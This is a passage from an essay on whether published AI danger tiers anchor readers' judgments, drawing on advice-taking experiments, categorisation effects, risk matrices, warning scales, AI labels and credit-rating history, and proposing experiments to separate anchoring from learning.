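The two developers use the same label and catch dangerous models at the same rate, differing only in how often they raise false alarms. A reader who responds only to the label and puts the chance of danger at 40% in both cases will be 22 points too high for the cautious developer and 27 points too low for the strict one. The last column shows that a cautious scheme is still useful, because a model that stays out of the top tier is very probably harmless.

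Developers sometimes act as a precaution. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections before it had established that the model required them. OpenAI's August warning about Astra was also precautionary, but its September statement was a finding and should have changed readers' judgments more. A headline containing the word "Critical" could have described either.

Readers can't look up the false alarm rate. Very few models have reached the top tiers, so no developer has the track record to calculate one, and nobody could count the mistakes without a much sharper definition of "dangerous". Readers have to rely on clues such as whether the developer described the rating as a finding or a precaution.

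### What people do with advice

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how far people move towards someone else's estimate. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something like the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. It is directly comparable with the weight in the formula for numbers. If the participant and the adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the correct weight is 0.5.

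People usually give advice less weight than that, with an average of 0.39 across 129 samples and about 17,000 participants. Even this average may be too high, because researchers commonly count a move away from the advice as zero, and because journals may favour studies in which advice had an effect. Most of the research comes from Western countries, but *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* found that people underused advice in China as well as Germany, though less so in China.

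One explanation for why people give advice too little weight is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Some discounting is also prudent, since an adviser may be careless or have a motive to mislead. A legislator reading a developer's assessment of its own product has far more reason to worry about motives than a participant estimating distances in a study.

The average also hides very different behaviour. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and sorted people's choices into declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. An average weight of 0.4 on a published AI rating might therefore mean that everyone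 moves 40% of the way towards it, or that most people don't move and a minority adopt it outright.

People give more weight to advice from credible sources, but the difference is smaller than might be expected. The average weight is about 0.48 when experimenters describe the adviser as good, 0.37 when they describe the adviser neutrally, and 0.32 when they describe the adviser as poor. The gap between the last two is too small to be sure of. So a score probably has more influence when it comes from a respected evaluator, but a score from a poor source has only slightly less influence than one from an unknown source. The weight also depends on how good the adviser seems, and the actual accuracy of the advice has no separate effect.

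When participants know nothing about an adviser's quality, they move about 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The danger of an AI model is highly uncertain, so readers may give a rating more weight than participants usually gave advice in these experiments. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't test judgments of AI danger.

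### Collins's objection

If people generally take too little advice, they may give published ratings too little weight rather than too much. Jason Collins (2025) argues something close to this in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. He discusses advice from AI systems rather than ratings of them, but the reasoning applies to both.

Collins criticises a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, who had online workers predict whether students would pass a class. In the second of two experiments, some workers made the predictions alone and others saw an AI system's prediction first. The researchers said the system was 85% accurate and chose training examples on which it was, but it was only around 60% accurate on the main task. When the system was wrong, the workers who saw its predictions did worse than those working alone. The researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

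Collins replies that the workers were using the information they had. They could have avoided these errors only by ignoring the system, which would have been foolish if it was as good as they had been told. When the system was right, seeing its predictions made them more accurate.

A calculation supports him. Suppose a worker alone is right 60% of the time, about as often as the system really was, and the worker's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is 85% accurate, it will be right in 79% of their disagreements, so the worker should normally defer to it. At the system's real accuracy of 60%, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. The workers' mistake came from the false 85% figure, and the people who supplied it were responsible. Similarly, if a developer overstates how well its tests detect danger, readers who believe it will estimate the danger wrongly without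 being biased.

Collins goes further and says that the usual problem is too little anchoring. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI generally did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. He also reanalysed data from an experiment in which participants could change ten of an algorithm's forecasts, and found that their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

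Collins is right that following advice differs from being anchored, and that an experiment has to allow for the value of the advice before it can find a bias. But if people responded only to information, a number they knew to be worthless would not move them. Two sets of experiments tested this. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same numbers to some people as advice and to others as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, as Collins would expect, but still shifted their answers. Their confidence was related to how far they moved only when the number was presented as advice, which suggests that they did not regard the anchors as informative. In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a dissertation on the overuse of worthless advice, Schultze (2010) found that people could not fully disregard random numbers from a computer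 even after learning that the numbers had no validity.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) found a larger effect in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*. They asked Israeli adults whether the chance of a recession in the next quarter was higher or lower than a randomly assigned figure, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 80% gave estimates 16 points higher, on average, than people who saw 10%. This is weaker evidence against Collins than it looks, because respondents weren't told that the figure was random. Some may have taken it as a hint, a possibility that Collins himself raises about questions of this kind.

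So people can give good ratings too little weight and still be anchored by bad ones. Someone might give a worthless rating a weight of 0.1 when it should get 0, and an excellent one a weight of 0.5 when it should get 0.8. Collins's claim that people adjust too far also rests on tasks where researchers can check the answers and where the algorithm is known to be better than the person. Neither condition holds for published estimates of how dangerous an AI system is.

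### Many followers of one rating

A reader usually encounters a rating more than once. The developer announces a tier, newspapers report it, a senator quotes it in a hearing and a commentator bases a column on it. Those who repeat the rating may all be right to trust it, but their repetition adds little evidence to the original announcement.

In the tier example, one announcement from the cautious developer should raise the reader's probability from 10% to 18%. If the reader hears the same tier from three more people and mistakes each report for a separate assessment of equal quality, the probability rises to 31%, then 47%, then 64%, almost as high as the strict developer's label would make it.

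If n equally accurate reviewers make errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average rating is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two. If every reviewer reads the developer's rating first and adjusts their own rating towards it, the correlation rises and the panel is equivalent to fewer independent reviewers, even though its members agree more.

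Sources whose errors depend on one another usually agree more and are less accurate (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021, *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*). Their agreement is misleading because people tend to read agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Whether readers give extra weight to opinions that all copy one rating may depend on how those opinions are presented. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give a set of outside opinions about the same total weight, almost regardless of how many there are. This wastes information when the opinions are independent, but it keeps people from overweighting a single rating when the opinions are all copies of it. But Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?*, start from the finding that people follow a combined estimate from several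 advisers more than a single adviser's. A phrase such as "experts agree that the model is Critical" combines the opinions without indicating how many of the experts looked at anything besides the developer's rating.

An outside evaluator who runs new tests adds evidence, even if the result matches the developer's. So does a reviewer who finds an error in the developer's reasoning. How much each person adds depends on how much they would have known without the rating.

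### Separating anchoring from learning

An experiment could measure how much of people's response to an AI rating is anchoring. Every participant would read the same file on a hypothetical model, covering its test results, its safeguards and who can use it. They would then estimate the chance that the model gives dangerous help, and say how sure they are. Participants would be told that the model is hypothetical, as Vivalt and Coville did with their aid programmes, so that no one is deceived about a real one.

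The researchers would next show each person a randomly chosen tier, or a randomly chosen score, and ask for a second estimate. They would also vary what people learn about where the rating came from:

- Some readers see the rating without any explanation, as they would in a news report.
- Some learn that the developer assigns the tier cautiously, to 90% of dangerous models and 45% of harmless ones.
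- Some learn that it assigns the tier strictly, to 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.
- Some learn that a computer picked the rating at random.
- Some see no rating and simply answer twice, which shows how much estimates drift anyway.

For a reader who starts at 10%, the formula gives 18% in the cautious group, 67% in the strict group and 10% in the random group. If readers in all three groups moved to 40%, they would be reacting to the word itself, and all 30 points of the shift in the random group would be anchoring. If their estimates were close to the formula's in each group, Collins would be right about AI ratings. There is no correct answer for the group without an explanation, but comparing it with the others would show how reliable people assume a rating to be.

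The file has to stay the same because a different tier would otherwise come with different evidence. Even then, a genuine tier can be informative to someone who has read the whole file, since an expert may have understood it better. The random group is needed because it is the only one in which the justified movement is exactly zero.

Researchers studying AI ratings should find out what participants believe before choosing which scores to show them. In their first attempt, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues used anchors of 5% and 40%, both below what most respondents already believed, and found a difference of only 3.5 points. When they later tried 51 anchors, everything from 0% to 40% produced an average estimate of about 43%. Researchers who used only scores below what most participants believe could wrongly conclude that people are immune to anchoring.

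They should also leave out the developer's name or vary it at random. Some people distrust particular companies, and a rating from one of those companies could change what these people think the government should do without changing their estimate of the danger.

A second survey some time later would show which effects last. *Inflation Expectations, Learning and Supermarket Prices*, an economic study in the United States and Argentina, used this method to separate learning from the effect of merely seeing a number. It defined anchoring as very short-lived, so any effect still present months later had to be learning. It also showed one group a made-up price rise of about 10%, whose influence on their inflation forecasts, if any, would be spurious. A gap of months may be long enough for anchoring to fade, but a week is too short. In the recession experiment, 4.7 of the 16 points remained after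 an average of nine days, although those respondents had received no information to learn from.

Recruiting the right people would be the hardest part. Vivalt and Coville could interview people only during breaks at week-long workshops, and averaged 23 participants per workshop. An experiment with five groups and several ratings needs hundreds of people, so researchers would probably have to run it with the public first, then repeat the most important comparison, between the cautious tier and the random one, with legislators' staff.

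## What sorting systems into tiers does to perceived danger

OpenAI's thresholds sort models into three groups in each area of capability: below High, High, and Critical. Capability rises in much smaller steps, so two models on either side of a threshold can be almost identical, while two in the same group can be very different. Readers can't tell how similar two models are from their groups alone. More information could help readers allow for this, but experiments on simpler quantities suggest that a category affects people's judgments even when they can see what it contains.

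### Lines and months

In the classic 1963 experiment, the psychologists Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes showed people eight lines, each about 5% longer than the last, and asked them to estimate the lengths. One group saw the letter A on the four shorter lines and B on the four longer ones. Other participants saw no letters, or letters in a random order. The first group judged the difference in length between the longest A line and the shortest B line to be greater than the others did.

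*Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the average estimates. With systematic letters, they were 17.3 cm for the short lines and 22.6 cm for the long ones, compared with 17.8 and 22.2 cm in the other conditions. The letters therefore widened the gap from 4.4 to 5.3 cm, or by about a fifth. The true gap was under 4 cm.

Krueger and Clement report that lines with the same letter did not look more alike in this experiment, although Tajfel and Wilkes noted that similarity grew somewhat as participants gained experience with the letters. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, a replication with Belgians and Americans, confirmed the main effect and found that its strength depended on how well people knew the unit they were using.

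Krueger and Clement found both effects when they used dates instead of the lines. They asked 177 students at Brown University to estimate the average temperature in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 days of the year. They compared estimates for pairs of days eight days apart, some within one month and others in neighboring months. Although the change of month has no effect on the weather, 85% of the students estimated bigger temperature changes between months than within them.

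A second experiment, with 188 students, used dates three days apart in March, April and May. Students who judged all three months estimated an average rise of 2.7°F between consecutive dates in different months, and 0.7°F between consecutive dates in the same month. The true figures were about 1.0°F and 1.2°F. The students' estimates within each month were too close together, which was enough to explain the jumps between months. Students who judged only one month did not make this error, so the effect seems to require at least two categories.

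If the same thing happens with AI tiers, readers will overrate a model's move from High to Critical and underrate the differences among Critical models. The second error could be more serious because OpenAI has no tier above Critical, so a future model could be far better than Astra at breaking into computers and still get the same rating.

Line lengths and temperatures are much simpler than the danger of an AI model, so applying those results to AI risk tiers is an extrapolation. A reader who doesn't know where a model sits within its tier is right to guess near the middle, but the label distorts judgment when the reader has better information, as people did when they were looking directly at the lines.

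### Two risks a hair apart

Many organisations assign tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of coloured cells with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A matrix would be an obvious way to carry out Caputo and colleagues' proposal that AI tiers reflect both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such grids can mislead their users.

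A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the main problems. Suppose likelihood counts as high at 10% or more, and damage at $100 million or more. Risks that are high on both are red, those high on only one are yellow, and the rest are green. Expected damage is the likelihood multiplied by the damage.

| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Expected damage | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9% | $200 million | $19.8 million | Yellow |
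| B | 10.1% | $200 million | $20.2 million | Red |
| C | 90% | $50 billion | $45 billion | Red |
| D | 9% | $10 billion | $900 million | Yellow |

A and B are practically the same risk, but they have different colours. B and C share a colour, although C is more than 2,000 times as large a risk. Cox called this range compression. The matrix also ranks B above D, although D's expected damage is about 45 times B's. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

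Risk matrices do worst when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be unlikely. For example, a 60% chance of losing $5 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $200 million are both rated yellow, with expected losses of $3 million and $0.2 million. A 9% chance of losing $90 million is rated green, although its expected loss is $8.1 million. Anyone who put each yellow risk ahead of the green one would be wrong in both comparisons, whereas a coin toss would be right about half the time. AI harms may well follow this pattern, since chatbots make minor mistakes every day and the disasters that safety frameworks cover have not happened.

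*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that organisations should replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That is good advice for hazards with a long record of accidents. For AI disasters, nobody can fill in the "expected damage" column with confidence, and a coarse tier may be as precise as the evidence allows. But a developer could still avoid the mistake of ranking B above D by sorting systems on a very rough estimate of expected harm.

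Cox's results concern the matrices themselves, but researchers have also tested how people read them. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues report two online experiments with 2,699 people in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind this work, reports in a leaflet that members of the public using a common type of matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons between risks right.

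The same leaflet reports that when people chose which risks to reduce, they favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this, so technical training may not protect against the bias. A developer or regulator with the same bias would put too much effort into getting a model just below a threshold, and too little into making it safer within its tier. This would be a cliff effect, in which a small change that crosses a category boundary causes a large change in behaviour. Investors face similar boundaries in bond ratings.

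### Hurricanes and terrorism alerts

Some public warning scales have been used for decades and show how tiers work outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence about cause and effect than experiments, because higher warnings usually accompany worse hazards, and people may be reacting to the hazard rather than the warning.

American forecasters rate hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5 by sustained wind speed. The category doesn't measure storm surge or flooding, which kill more people than wind does. Hurricane Florence had weakened from Category 4 to Category 1 by the time it reached North Carolina in 2018, where it caused catastrophic flooding. Robert Meyer and colleagues surveyed coastal residents in 2012 as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached, and found that they mistakenly saw wind as the greatest threat. The wind scale may have encouraged this belief, but the surveys can't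 show that it did, because people might fear wind more than water anyway.

Similarly, a capability tier leaves out a model's safeguards. If a developer's next model were rated one tier lower but had half the safeguards, readers might still relax.

The US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts ran from 2002 to 2011 with five colours from green to red, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. A warning that applies almost all the time gives people almost no reason to change their minds, since they would see it whether or not an attack was coming. Similarly, if every leading model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, the label would no longer help anyone compare those models, but it could still alarm people who had never seen it before.

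Weather services increasingly take likelihood into account. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give the example of a rule that issues a warning whenever the chance of a wind gust above 90 km/h is at least 10%. Under that rule, a 9% chance brings no warning, and a 10% chance brings the same warning as near certainty. The UK Met Office chooses the colour of its warnings from a matrix of likelihood and impact, and a tick marks the cell that applies. The tick distinguishes a probable nuisance from an improbable disaster of the same colour, but someone who hears only "yellow warning" on the radio can't tell which it is.

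### Labels on AI products

Experiments with labels on AI products are more relevant, although the labels certify good practice instead of rating danger. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss adults. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing seal that companies earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

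Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI for each, from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively.

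These increases are moderate, and the label may not have caused all of them. Every participant gave the first rating without the label and the second with it, and no comparison group gave both ratings without it. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which made the purpose of the survey fairly obvious.

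Some of the increase was probably justified, because an audit of a system's security is a reason to trust it more. But the label did not measure how often a diagnosis or hiring recommendation would be correct. Some interviewees noticed this and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 thought the official definition of "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected it to mean. Only 55% of survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 71% said it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision.

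A label with several levels resembles a system of risk tiers. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested one at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. The 102 participants rated their trust in an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without labels and then with labels showing a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell with each higher level. Labels in words produced more trust than graphical ones, which suggests that the form of a rating also affects trust.

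Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as products with the intermediate label. Pfeuffer considers this unjustified, since participants had no information about the unlabelled products' security. But the middle of the scale is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing, and people may also choose it when they have no opinion. Because participants rated the unlabelled products before seeing any labels, the experiment can't show how people judge an unlabelled product when they know that others have labels.

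### When a label is missing

Most AI labels people see on social media describe where a post's content came from. They are useful evidence here because readers also use them to judge whether the content is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an "AI-generated" label on a text. Those who saw the label considered the text less accurate. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results.

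The labels probably work through inference rather than anchoring, because people have beliefs about how reliable AI-generated content is. The wording of a label matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings discouraged sharing more. A tier name that sounds like a warning, such as "Critical", may likewise change behaviour more than a neutral one.

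The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and its partners also studied what happens to unlabeled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 social media posts. Half had AI-generated images and half had images made by people. Within each half, six posts made a true claim and six made a false one. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-generated images, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

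People correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they were not. But participants in the two groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

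CISPA's own summary, *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), reports that people were more likely to believe unlabelled content, even when it was false. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that belief rose in false claims with human-made images but did not change measurably in true claims with such images.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, and so taken a missing label as a sign of truth (the implied truth effect). Or the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception, such as real photographs with false captions. They also note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no such side effect, so it may depend on the kind of content.

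Research on other warnings makes the first explanation plausible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), posts without a credibility warning gain credibility when other posts have one, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The same paper describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust in it only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This resembles the result for months, where the categories affected people's estimates only if they were judging more than one.

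By analogy, once people are used to seeing some AI models labeled "Critical", they may assume that models without the label are safe. That is a fair conclusion about a model that its developer has tested thoroughly and found to be below the threshold, but not about a model that nobody has tested or one from a company that has no tiers. Someone reading a news report would be unable to tell these models apart, because none of them would carry the label.

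### How people rate AI systems without seeing a tier

To find out what a tier adds, researchers need to know how people judge AI systems without one. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Its main analysis covered 1,413 of the 1,421 people recruited in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant read one-sentence descriptions of four AI systems, drawn at random from a list of 48, and rated the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, from 0 (no risk at all) to 6 (extreme risk).

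The researchers had classified the systems under the AI Act, counting everything below high risk as minimal. Twelve were minimal-risk, such as a system that summarises books. Another 26 were high-risk, such as one that grades exams, and 10 were in the unacceptable tier, such as one that infers students' emotions in class. Participants did not see these classifications, so the study provides a baseline for judgments made without an official tier. It can't show whether a tier would have anchored them.

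Participants rated all three groups as moderately risky. Average ratings across all systems ranged from 2.6 for risks to the environment to 3.8 for risks to personal data. The largest gap between the minimal and unacceptable groups was 0.67 points, for the right to liberty. For most of the rights and values, ratings of high-risk systems and systems the Act bans did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

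Respondents' views on regulation were similar. The researchers estimate that about 9% of responses favoured banning a minimal-risk system, 14% a high-risk one and 18% one in the unacceptable tier. Even for minimal-risk systems, 89% favoured some regulation, which could include a ban.

Lima and colleagues conclude that the public may not distinguish between the levels of risk that different AI systems pose, and that people may prefer minimum standards for all of them. The flat ratings could have other causes. The descriptions were short, and the researchers suggest that participants may have imagined several versions of each system, some riskier than others. The questionnaire may also have pushed answers towards the middle, because it asked about all 13 rights and values for every system. Someone rating the risk that a book summariser poses to a fair trial may well settle for "moderate".

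These ratings leave a lot of room for a tier to change people's minds. The Act bans an emotion detector and leaves a book summariser to voluntary standards, yet the public's ratings of such systems differ by less than a point. If people saw the official tier first, their ratings might move towards the extremes, much as the labels A and B made people exaggerate the difference between the short and long lines. Some of that movement would be learning, because the tier reflects the judgment of lawmakers who studied the risks.

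Researchers could test this by repeating the survey with the same 48 descriptions, showing one group the correct tier for each system and another group an openly random one. Systems such as the exam grader would be good to start with because the public already rates them near the middle of the scale, so their ratings could move in either direction.

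## What credit ratings show about reliance on an official grade

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that the borrower will fail to repay it. Investors have used these grades since 1909, and American regulators have written them into rules since the 1930s. Ratings are the closest thing to a long trial of published risk tiers, with participants who lose money when they judge badly. It is hard to tell why people follow them. A bond's price often falls after a downgrade, but that alone doesn't show that investors changed their minds about the borrower.

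The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to C. Most grades have finer steps called notches, such as BBB+ and BBB−. The most important line separates "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, from lower-rated bonds, which are called "speculative", "high-yield" or "junk". Moody's, S&P and Fitch do most of the grading.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe how the agencies switched in the 1970s to charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow. The agencies therefore earn their income from the parties whose risk they judge, and those parties want high grades because high grades make borrowing cheaper.

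Investors may follow a rating because they believe it, because a rule requires them to, or because they expect other investors to follow it. Only belief can involve anchoring, since the other two can change what investors do without changing what they think of the bond. The difference also affects which remedies work, because better information might correct a mistaken belief but won't help an insurer required by a rule to sell a bond it considers sound.

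### Investors who believe the rating

The first credit ratings provide the clearest evidence that investors believed the grades. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied what happened after John Moody published a book of letter grades for railroad bonds in April 1909. No regulation or investment contract referred to ratings yet, so rules could not explain any effect on prices.

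Some bonds received a worse grade than their market price implied. Their yields rose by 14 to 26 basis points relative to other bonds with the same grade, or about 3% to 5% of the average yield. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

Moody had little private information. He worked mostly from accounts that he and his competitors had already published, and Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce his grades from such data. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a simple letter helped less-informed investors interpret figures they had found difficult. In line with this, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for rated bonds, which suggests that investors worried less about trading with someone better informed. Bad grades had little effect on railroads with leading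 investment bankers on their boards, perhaps because investors already trusted those bankers to oversee the company.

By analogy, people could learn something from an AI tier even if they had the whole system card. But Bernstein and colleagues note that a rater can have a large effect on a market and still be wrong. Within months of Moody's book, the financial press was also printing tables of bonds with the same grade but different yields, and recommending trades based on the differences. Such trades make sense if bonds with the same grade are equally risky, but otherwise they wipe out a correct price difference. This mistake is similar to that of the students in Providence, who underestimated temperature changes within a month.

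On 26 April 1982, Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones for the first time, for all bonds at once and without warning. An A bond, for example, became A1, A2 or A3. Nothing had happened to the borrowers, so the only news was a more exact version of Moody's opinion. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) found that bonds gained value when the new grade was better than expected and lost value when it was worse. *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) also found that yields changed on the bonds that Moody's marked down.

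Bernstein and colleagues doubt that tests like this can isolate investors' belief in the ratings, because many rules depended on ratings by then. A bond that ended up one notch above junk had become more likely to fall to junk and lose its regulated buyers. That risk alone might have led investors to pay less for it.

Kliger and Sarig's results for shares weaken this objection. When a company's bonds rose, its shares fell, and the company's total value did not change. Investors' belief in the ratings would explain this pattern, because if a company of a given value is less likely to default, its bonds are worth more and its shares are worth less. Extra demand from regulated buyers would also raise bond prices, but it would give investors no obvious reason to sell the shares.

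### The closest thing to anchoring

People can believe a rating without being anchored by it, since Moody's opinion may have deserved the attention it got. To detect anchoring, researchers need a part of the rating that carries no information about the borrower. Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, found something close to this in the habits of the individual analysts who propose the ratings.

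Some credit analysts are consistently more generous or harsher than others. Fracassi and colleagues measured these leanings by comparing analysts at different agencies who rated the same company in the same quarter. Their data covered 1,721 American companies between 2000 and 2011. The leanings accounted for 27% to 30% of the variation between agencies' ratings of the same company, far more than any general difference between the agencies did.

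When an analyst's general tendency to rate generously or harshly shifted a bond's rating by one notch, the bond's spread, its extra yield over a safe bond, changed by 35 basis points, compared with 49 for a notch due to everything else in the rating. Investors therefore discounted the tendency by only about 30%. If they recognised it, they should have ignored it entirely, because an analyst's usual generosity is no evidence about a particular borrower. Over the following quarters, spreads tended to widen for companies with generous analysts and narrow for those with harsh ones, which suggests that the earlier prices had been wrong.

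This may not count as anchoring, because most investors probably didn't know how much of a grade came from the analyst's temperament. They may have resembled the workers in Rastogi's experiment, who responded sensibly to an AI system after hearing an inflated figure for its accuracy. But Fracassi and colleagues estimated each analyst's leaning from past ratings alone, so a diligent investor could have roughly corrected for it at the time. Investors did correct fully for leanings in highly rated bonds. They corrected more when several agencies covered a company and less when the company was hard to assess, for example because it was small or young.

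If this carries over to AI, people would find it hardest to recognize a biased risk tier when the system is new and only its developer has graded it, as is true of most frontier models on the day of their release.

Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, in *Anchoring on Credit Spreads*, make a more direct case for anchoring in credit markets, although the anchor is an old price rather than a rating. They studied 15,536 bank loans made from 1987 to 2008 to companies that had borrowed before. A company that had last borrowed when spreads were high tended to pay more on its new loan than a similar company that had last borrowed when spreads were low. On average, the new spread was about 20% of the way from the current market level to the company's old spread.

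If two otherwise identical companies had old spreads 100 basis points apart, their new spreads would be about 20 basis points apart, which is an anchoring index of 0.2. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune produced an index of 0.36, so the effect was smaller among professionals negotiating over large sums than in the laboratory. Dougal and colleagues estimate a typical error of perhaps 15 basis points, which costs one side about $375,000 a year on an average loan of $250 million.

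Companies that had borrowed at high spreads did not differ from those that had borrowed at low spreads in profitability, debt or later share returns, which suggests that the old spread was not a useful clue to the borrower's health. The pattern also persisted when the company changed banks, so the renewal of old loans on familiar terms can't fully explain it. Some loans repeated the old spread exactly. Average spreads rose by about 35% between the years just before the 2008 crisis and the crisis itself, yet the most common change for a company that borrowed in both periods was zero.

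Dougal and colleagues can't rule out loss aversion. Negotiators who treat the last deal as normal will fight harder against terms that are worse for them, even if they know what the loan is worth. The old spread would then affect the bargain without affecting anyone's estimate of the risk.

The effect was stronger for companies without a credit rating. Dougal and colleagues suggest that a rating leaves lenders with less private information and so less room to bargain. A current rating might therefore reduce the influence of an older, less relevant number. That would be a reason to publish AI ratings despite anchoring, since a legislator without a new rating may rely on whatever figure they heard last year.

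### When a rule requires investors to act

In the 1930s, American regulators began to bar banks from buying bonds rated below BBB. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, made brokerage firms hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. For this purpose, it counted only grades from agencies it recognised. Regulators of insurance, pensions and other industries then adopted the same approach. *Bond Ratings Matter* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2002 Senate count of at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations that referred to recognised ratings.

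These rules turned a rating into what the legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license". A high enough grade lets banks, insurers and pension funds buy an issuer's bonds when they otherwise could not. An agency could sell issuers this licence even if nobody thought its opinions were any good.

Rules like these produce mechanical reliance, in which people act on a rating by rule or habit without making their own assessment. Insurers hold more than a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, and regulations limit how much junk debt they may own or make them hold much more capital against it. When a bond drops from BBB− to BB+, for example, an insurer short of capital may have to sell it, whatever its own analysts think.

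In *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) examined records of insurers' trades and found that the insurers under the tightest regulatory constraints were the most likely to sell downgraded bonds.

Price changes after a downgrade help show whether investors sold because rules forced them to or because they believed the rating. If investors only learned from the downgrade that a company was in worse shape than they had thought, the price should fall and stay down. Ellul and colleagues found that the bonds most exposed to forced selling fell significantly and then recovered, so the sellers had accepted less than the bonds were worth. The drop appeared to be larger when insurers as a group were in trouble and other buyers were short of money. The prices of many other downgraded bonds barely moved, so the damage came from a downgrade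 combined with a rule that forced many owners to sell at once.

This is a cliff effect in the strict sense, since BBB− and BB+ differ almost entirely in what the rules require.

### Expecting others to follow

Even an investor who distrusts ratings, and whom no rule requires to use them, has a reason to consider them. Anyone who may need to sell a bond next year has to think about what buyers will pay, and many buyers will look at its rating. The rating then works as a convention that each person follows because the others do.

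The best evidence for this comes from a 2005 change in how Lehman Brothers, then a large investment bank, classified bonds for its indices. These indices were widely used lists of bonds that fund managers measured their performance against. When the agencies disagreed, Lehman had always used the lower of a bond's Moody's and S&P grades. On 24 January it announced that from 1 July it would instead use the middle grade of Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

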